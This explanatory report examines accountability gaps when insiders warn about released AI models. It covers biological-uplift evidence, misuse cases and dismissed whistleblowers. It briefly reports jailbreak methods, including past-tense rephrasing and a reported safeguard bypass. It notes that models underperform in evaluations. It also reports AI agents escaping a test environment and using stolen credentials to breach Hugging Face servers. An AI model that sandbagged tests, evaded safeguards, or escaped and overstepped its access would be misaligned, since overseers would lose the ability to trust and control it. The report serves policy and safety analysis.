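# Accountability gaps when insiders warn of misuse of released AI models

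## What is an accountability gap when someone warns about a released AI model?

An accountability gap is a point at which an insider's warning about a released AI model can stop because no rule requires anyone to pass it on or act on it. For instance, the agency that receives the warning may have no obligation to investigate. Developers sometimes learn after releasing a model that it can help people do serious harm, and the first to notice may be one person who built or tested it and must then decide whom to tell. The subject involves AI regulation, product safety and the law on whistleblowing, which is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger, usually by people with inside knowledge of an organisation. Much of the concern is about biological weapons, although researchers still dispute how much practical help current models give.

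### What release means

A released model is an AI model that people outside the developer can use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of release options, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose every component is free to download. The point on that spectrum where the developer can no longer withdraw the model matters to anyone who later discovers a danger.

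A hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers. Users type into an app, or their own software sends requests to the model, and some developers also let customers fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further on examples of their own. Under all of these arrangements the developer can change the safeguards for everybody at once, or end access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. (Many people call such models "open source", but their developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.)

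A company can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did in June 2026. On June 12 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide by the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

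Nobody can do that with an open-weight model. Download sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers. But people who already have the file can keep running it, pass it on, ignore any repaired version, and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because the risk crosses borders and nobody can reverse it.

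Developers cannot fully recall a hosted model either. Suspending access does not undo what users have already learned, and someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, as users of open-weight models can. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Insiders and what they know

An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor or an outside evaluator who has non-public knowledge of a model. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a developer's model without being on its staff. The category has to be this wide because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

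These people may see a danger before any regulator does because they have more information. Developers know what went into the training data, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that much of this stays undisclosed. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limits and risks, and have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. The signatories were arguing for their own freedom to speak, but the independent review by Bengio and colleagues supports their factual claim that companies hold undisclosed information.

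The imbalance is worst for models that a company uses only in-house. For these models, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need facts about a system to show that they have jurisdiction over it, but cannot demand those facts until they have shown jurisdiction. Release eases the problem because a government scientist can open an account and query a hosted model like anyone else. But the scientist usually cannot see the record of failed internal tests or the logs of what other users have tried.

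Evidence from outside AI points the same way. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. In at least 90% of the cases, the whistleblower was an employee of the organisation at fault. The lists cover famous cases in which the warning got out, so the figure doesn't measure how often insiders notice something and keep quiet. Outsiders also sometimes find the problem first, as with Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, two people in the sample who had never worked for the organisations they exposed.

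### The six links

For a warning to make anyone safer, six things have to go right:

1. Someone notices the danger.
2. That person may lawfully say so.
3. There is somewhere to say it.
4. Whoever hears the warning must assess it.
5. The body that assesses it can compel a remedy.
6. The remedy works.

An accountability gap is a missing link in this chain. A warning needs all six links, so small weaknesses compound. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of warnings would lead to a working remedy.

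The links are not independent, which probably makes things worse. In Beri and Baker's cases, doubt that anyone would act on a report often deterred people from making one, as did fear of retaliation and social pressure. An office that lets reports pile up therefore discourages future ones. Contracts can also silence people. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry that a frank answer would breach them, even when their company has invited outside reviewers to check its safety practices.

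People who discuss "whistleblower protection" for AI often run together several legal ideas that belong to different links. The table separates them.

| Term | Whom it binds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | The employer | A report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it |
| Duty to report | A company or person who knows of a danger or incident | A legal obligation to tell an authority about it |
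| Duty to follow up | Whoever receives a warning | A legal obligation to assess it and respond |
| Corrective power | The company, once an authority uses the power | Legal authority to make a company fix, restrict or withdraw a model |

A law can protect employees who warn about a released AI model without requiring anyone to act on the warning. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, bars employers from retaliating against certain employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one of certain listed AI dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless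 someone has broken the law. It also finds that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

The suspension of Fable 5 had nearly the opposite defect. An authority forced a company to act: the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk. But concerns about the model's safeguards had travelled through informal back channels, with no established process for weighing them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specifics. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the reported bypass, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws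 that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it accepted in the same statement that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

That complaint is relevant to insiders too, because an insider can be wrong. A duty to follow up also protects the company, since a competent assessment can refute a warning as well as confirm it.

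A warning can still work when a link is missing, because companies can and do act voluntarily. Before Fable, Anthropic had given selected companies and government agencies early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could repair their systems first. SecureBio called this an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to behave responsibly. The links matter most when a company doesn't make that choice, or when its own people cannot agree on what the evidence shows.

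### Why the launch date matters

Many safety duties apply before launch. Under SB 53, for example, developers must publish a report on a model's features and risks before they deploy it or a substantially modified version. It makes sense to impose duties at this stage, and with open-weight models there is almost no other time to do so, because nobody can recall the copies. But a developer can base its launch decision only on what it knows at the time.

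Safeguards that held in testing can fail later. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers bypassed models' safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers worked with the company and together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks forbidden help of all kinds, but Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find one eventually. A developer that expects this needs a way to learn about it when it happens.

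Users also use models in ways that nobody tested, and problems can go unnoticed. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the change.

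Tests also improve, so a model that has not changed can pass one year's test and fail the next. Evaluators learn to disguise dangerous requests more thoroughly, or to draw out abilities that a model did not show under earlier questioning. Models sometimes perform below their ability in evaluations, which makes a reassuring early result harder to trust.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a risk-management profile from NIST, the US standards agency, both call for monitoring models once they are in use. Monitoring helps people notice problems, but whether it leads to a repair depends on who has to read the results and what they can order.

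### A hypothetical evaluator

Suppose a biology evaluator tests a hosted model two months after launch and finds that, despite its safeguards, it gives expert-level help with designing a dangerous biological agent. The developer tested the model before launch and has not clearly broken any law. No one has been hurt. The evaluator tells her managers, and they disagree about the finding.

The evaluator and her managers may disagree in good faith. Their dispute is about biological uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful biological task with the model than with other available resources. A model can give impressive answers in a test and still add little for someone who has to make things work in a laboratory. Futurism, summarising a New York Times report, described a real dispute of this kind, in which a researcher who had tested an unnamed company's chatbot considered its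 safety changes insufficient. Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy, Alex Sanderford, responded to similar expert concerns and distinguished sharply between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need in order to act. The evaluator's sceptical managers could say the same, and they might be right. An expert would have to examine the evidence, but the evaluator cannot simply post it online, because instructions for getting the dangerous help out of the model would themselves be hazardous.

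The law may not cover her warning even if she is correct. Many whistleblower rules protect reports of illegal conduct, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the most serious risks from advanced AI are not yet illegal. A duty to report that begins only once an incident has caused harm would not cover her finding either. The technical response is easier because the model is hosted, so the developer could tighten its safeguards or suspend it for everyone as soon as it decided to.

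Her employment status also matters because it affects her legal protection. An employee of the developer, a contractor and someone at an outside testing organisation could all report the same finding, with the same risk to the public. However, LawAI found that SB 53's safeguards against retaliation do not extend to contractors or outside evaluation providers.

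## How strong is the evidence that released models help with biological weapons?

The biology evaluator in the hypothetical case would have to show that the model makes a dangerous task easier than it already was. The evidence on this is mixed. Chatbots help novices a great deal with questions and planning tasks done at a computer, but they made at most a modest difference in the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025.

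### How researchers measure uplift

To measure biological uplift, researchers compare the success rate of people who have the model with that of similar people who don't. They can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other, and the results can give very different impressions. In an invented example, 2 in 1,000 novices complete a difficult procedure with the internet alone, and 10 in 1,000 complete it with a chatbot as well. The ratio is 5, which sounds alarming, but the difference is 0.8 percentage points and 99% of the chatbot users still fail. On an easier procedure, a rise from 40% to 60% gives a ratio of only 1.5 but a difference of 20 points.

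Even a small difference could matter. If 50 people attempted the difficult procedure, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and one success with a pandemic pathogen might be enough to cause a pandemic. A ratio therefore means little without the starting rate and the likely number of attempts.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

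The choice of comparison group matters too. In a trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten novices drew up plans with a pre-launch version of the model Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a rival model. The developer reasonably wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from existing models. But every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much either model adds to an internet search. The developer still concluded that neither offers novices "material bio uplift", though it acknowledged that the study was not statistically significant.

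### Trials with novices

The main laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without chatbots. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The chatbots ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

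Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. The researchers had expected many more people to complete the tasks. They calculated afterwards that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

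For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group reached the step. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range probably rules out a very large average effect for novices using those models, but it is also consistent with no effect.

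The gain may have been small because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a clearer effect. In a companion survey, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These forecasters had just overestimated the trial's results, but their judgement illustrates that danger need not rise in proportion to laboratory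 uplift.

Novices gain much more from chatbots on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 is evidently a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), since the ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems, average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the chatbot users did slightly worse.

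Better models cannot explain the contrast with Active Site's result, because participants in both studies had models from the same families. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published trials, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 among the models in the computer-based study. The tasks did differ, since a novice can copy a chatbot's correct answer in a computer-based test but has to handle the cells themselves in a laboratory.

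The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That is desk work, but the institute's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. All of these trials used models that are now about a year old or older, so Active Site's result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models of December 2026.

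### Expert comparisons and developers' own tests

Models now beat specialists on many written tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, recent models score up to 60% above the expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

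These comparisons do not measure uplift, because no one in them uses the model to carry out a task. SecureBio also calculated its scores only from questions that the model answered, and cautioned that they do not show how much help users would get with safeguards on. An evaluator warning about a hosted model would have to show that its safeguards fail. The scores are more relevant to an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards with further training.

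Developers also run trials with people, and the results have changed over time. In 2024, neither a randomised exercise with 15 teams nor Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found significant uplift. A year later, Anthropic reported 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections at launch and called this "a precautionary decision". In July 2025, OpenAI likewise chose to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High capability" in biology, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

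The ratio for Opus 4 shows how little can be concluded from such a figure alone. A model can more than double a novice's score on a planning exercise and still be of little use to a trained scientist. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that its tests had clearly shown that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

Later tests are harder to interpret. An outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, describes a virology trial in which participants using that model wrote plans with 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so differences of about one error may be noise.

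Anthropic's judgements have nevertheless become more worrying. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026 it judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

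OpenAI's latest tests are mixed too. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026; excerpted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*), two leading experts tried to get new threat ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. In another test, the model ran a simulated laboratory. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on that test would be worrying, so an insider who thought the result was dangerous could not cite a threshold that the model had exceeded.

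### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. They need separate treatment from chatbots, which can explain a procedure to a novice, because they can propose molecules that do not exist in nature, usually for people who already know what to do with them.

General-purpose models and specialised biological tools have started to overlap. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a general-purpose OpenAI model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to all five targets tried. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news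 site 凤凰网, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, had reported 19%. OpenAI's experiment also used specialised models to supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test.

Many medicines bind to a target. The experiment shows that a general model can contribute to real molecular design, though about nine in ten of its designs failed. The experiment did not test whether anyone could make a harmful protein, produce it in quantity, or deliver it.

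Researchers have also used AI to design whole viruses. In September 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that genome-design models had produced 16 working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) from roughly 300 candidates. The team started from a small, well-studied phage and had the skill and equipment to build and test the candidates. Nobody has used this method to show that a model can design a virus that infects people.

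### Anthropic's five cases

Trials cannot show who is using a released model or for what, but the company that hosts it can see some of this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development.

| What the user was working on | What Claude contributed | How the safeguards responded |
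|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Editing of later research write-ups | Blocked every request tied to the application |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
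| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete draft in about an hour, from Opus 5 | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, for new painkillers and other drugs | Help with developing both | Let most of it through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Research help, and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague at the user's request | Let most of it through |

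The safeguards let the last two projects through by design, because the classifier targets known weapons with catastrophic potential and both projects involved new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. The people behind the chikungunya platform returned within days, and their software used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

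The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, and it judged that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mostly clerical. A separate check of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

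Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, took a much darker view of the same cases, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published facts fit Anthropic's reading better, since nobody in the five cases states a weapons aim and the venom and toxin projects had largely medical goals. But the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and people in all five cases hid their locations. Anthropic also points out that most scientists in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even an honest user's account of a project might not reveal its purpose. Anthropic withheld the institutions' names, so readers cannot determine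 for themselves which reading is right.

### What still stands in the way

Sceptics can point to several obstacles that remain after a model gives a good answer, including hands-on skill and access to materials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that limited practical know-how remains a significant barrier for non-experts. Active Site's trial gave participants a stocked laboratory, so it did not test whether they could obtain materials, as an attacker would have to.

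DNA-synthesis screening is a further obstacle. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, although Microsoft researchers have shown that AI-redesigned toxins could pass some of these checks. Without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software. That test result is worrying, but an attacker would also have to receive the DNA and make it work.

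These obstacles hold back novices more than trained scientists. The bird flu researcher probably had access to virus samples already, and the orthopoxvirus application described a high-containment laboratory. For people like these, the model might save time or supply knowledge from a neighbouring field, which a trial with undergraduates would not detect. There is less public evidence on experts, and the dispute over how much models add is partly about which users to worry about.

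### What an insider could reasonably believe

An insider in December 2026 could reasonably believe that the best models, without safeguards, give real help with planning and troubleshooting dangerous biological work, and that some could help a person with basic training make progress towards a known weapon. Anthropic has said this about its own models. She would have much less evidence of how much a particular model raises the chance of an attack. Researchers cannot ethically run the decisive experiment, so they use harmless stand-ins, and the result then depends on assumptions about who would try and what they could obtain. This affects her legal position because some protections depend on the size of the danger.

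An insider can more easily prove a narrower claim, such as that a model answers a class of requests its developer meant it to refuse, because this doesn't require estimating the odds of an attack. In October 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, SecureBio found that a version of the model with its outer filters off refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading DNA screening, while earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported the refusal rate to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

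## What has happened when insiders raised the alarm?

Most of the best-known warnings from AI company employees have been about security, testing or company culture, and few have been about a danger in a released model. The companies generally replied that they took safety seriously, and several of the people who spoke up resigned or lost their jobs. One warning did lead to a repair, but it came from Microsoft researchers who had found a flaw in other organisations' software.

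| Who raised the alarm | Subject | Did it concern a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | Freedom to criticise AI companies | No |
| An OpenAI safety executive, dismissed in January 2026 | A planned product, and child safety | Mainly a product that had not launched |
| Two OpenAI employees, months before July 2026 | Monitoring of new models during tests | No |
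| Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction risk and the conduct of AI companies | No particular model |
| David Robinson of OpenAI, October 2026 | Safety culture and the pace of launches | Partly, since he objected to fixing problems after release |
| Three OpenAI researchers, October 2026 | Monitoring of advanced models, and access for outside evaluators | Not directly |
| Microsoft researchers, 2023 to 2025 | AI-designed toxins that passed DNA-synthesis screening | Yes, publicly available biological design tools |

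### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). When he left, OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, even though, according to Sayidali and colleagues, this put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity (a stake in the company that he had already earned). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause.

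Many departing employees face both a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's private information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. Someone who has signed both can't describe an internal test result or say that the company's published safety report looks inadequate.

Equity gives these agreements much of their force. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, so a former employee may depend on its goodwill for years. Even if the company never takes the shares back, an employee deciding whether to speak has to consider the chance that it will.

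Immigration status can add to the pressure to stay silent. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled employees, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A dispute with a manager could therefore force the worker's whole family to move abroad. This probably affects who speaks publicly, but the effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent for this reason rarely tell reporters why.

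Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. All four of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, they asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
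2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employee who judged wrongly could expose trade secrets or, in a case about biology, hazardous details. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Both are internal, whereas the signatories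 had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and independent experts.

Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI protected its model weights and technical secrets too weakly against foreign spies. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. He says that the human resources department then gave him an official warning for doing so, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later dismissed him, but has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

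### The executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the firing came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the discrimination allegation.

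Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, use the case to argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with an unrelated complaint having arrived in those weeks. A court would want to know when managers first considered dismissing her and how they had treated similar complaints against other people. Without those records, the public cannot tell which explanation is right.

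### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In the best-documented warning, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while it was still testing them. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of its report.

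In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to find information they needed for a task.

OpenAI's executives read the employees' emails and replied to them, despite the headline that the company ignored the employees. They weighed the concern against the launch schedule and chose the schedule. A better reporting channel would not have helped here, because the warning had already reached people with the power to act on it. Of the six links that a warning needs, the missing ones were later in the chain, where no one outside the company had to assess the warning or could overrule the decision.

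OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some of its AI development and was changing its research and testing, but accepted that it needed to improve faster. His reply appears in 杨's Chinese summary of the Times article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Earlier in September, OpenAI had begun introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

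Better monitoring might have stopped the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees' general point, but the company built those monitors after it knew what had gone wrong, so the replay is an easier test than the one its staff faced at the time. It is also unclear whether the employees had asked for anything similar.

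Congress learned of the emails late. Representative Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI about its security incidents, and the company replied on August 31. In an October letter, Casar and 19 other House Democrats complained that this reply did not mention the employees' warnings. They included 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13.

Other employees had raised security concerns for much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff began complaining before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and took their concerns to top leaders and the board. One complaint was that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could also see the details of many unrelated projects. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

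This matters for released models because a hosted model stays under its developer's control only while nobody steals the weights. OpenAI said that the shared code store did not contain its model weights, that it kept much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, the month after OpenAI disclosed the breach, an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The breach may have prompted changes that years of complaints had not, although OpenAI may have planned some of the work before then.

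### Two public resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He has since repeated the warning in testimony. The Center for AI Safety reported the resignation in its newsletter *AISN #81*, along with the views of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon therefore seem to agree that the danger is serious and to disagree about whether the companies are handling it acceptably.

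Coxon's warning concerns where the whole industry is heading, which no single fix would address, so a regulator would struggle to act on it. A legislature could respond with new rules, but an agency that fixes faulty products would need to know which model was dangerous and in what way.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the start of October after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appeared. He wrote that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

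Robinson wanted AI companies to plan slowly and carefully and have several layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that a single human mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

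In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put its schedule first. But Robinson's argument was about problems that testing misses, and the cancellation doesn't show whether the company can deal with those.

### The three researchers dismissed in October

News broke on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang was a programme manager.

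OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it has not published the details. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

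The researchers say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Each of them also describes the dismissal differently:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished the job.
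- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

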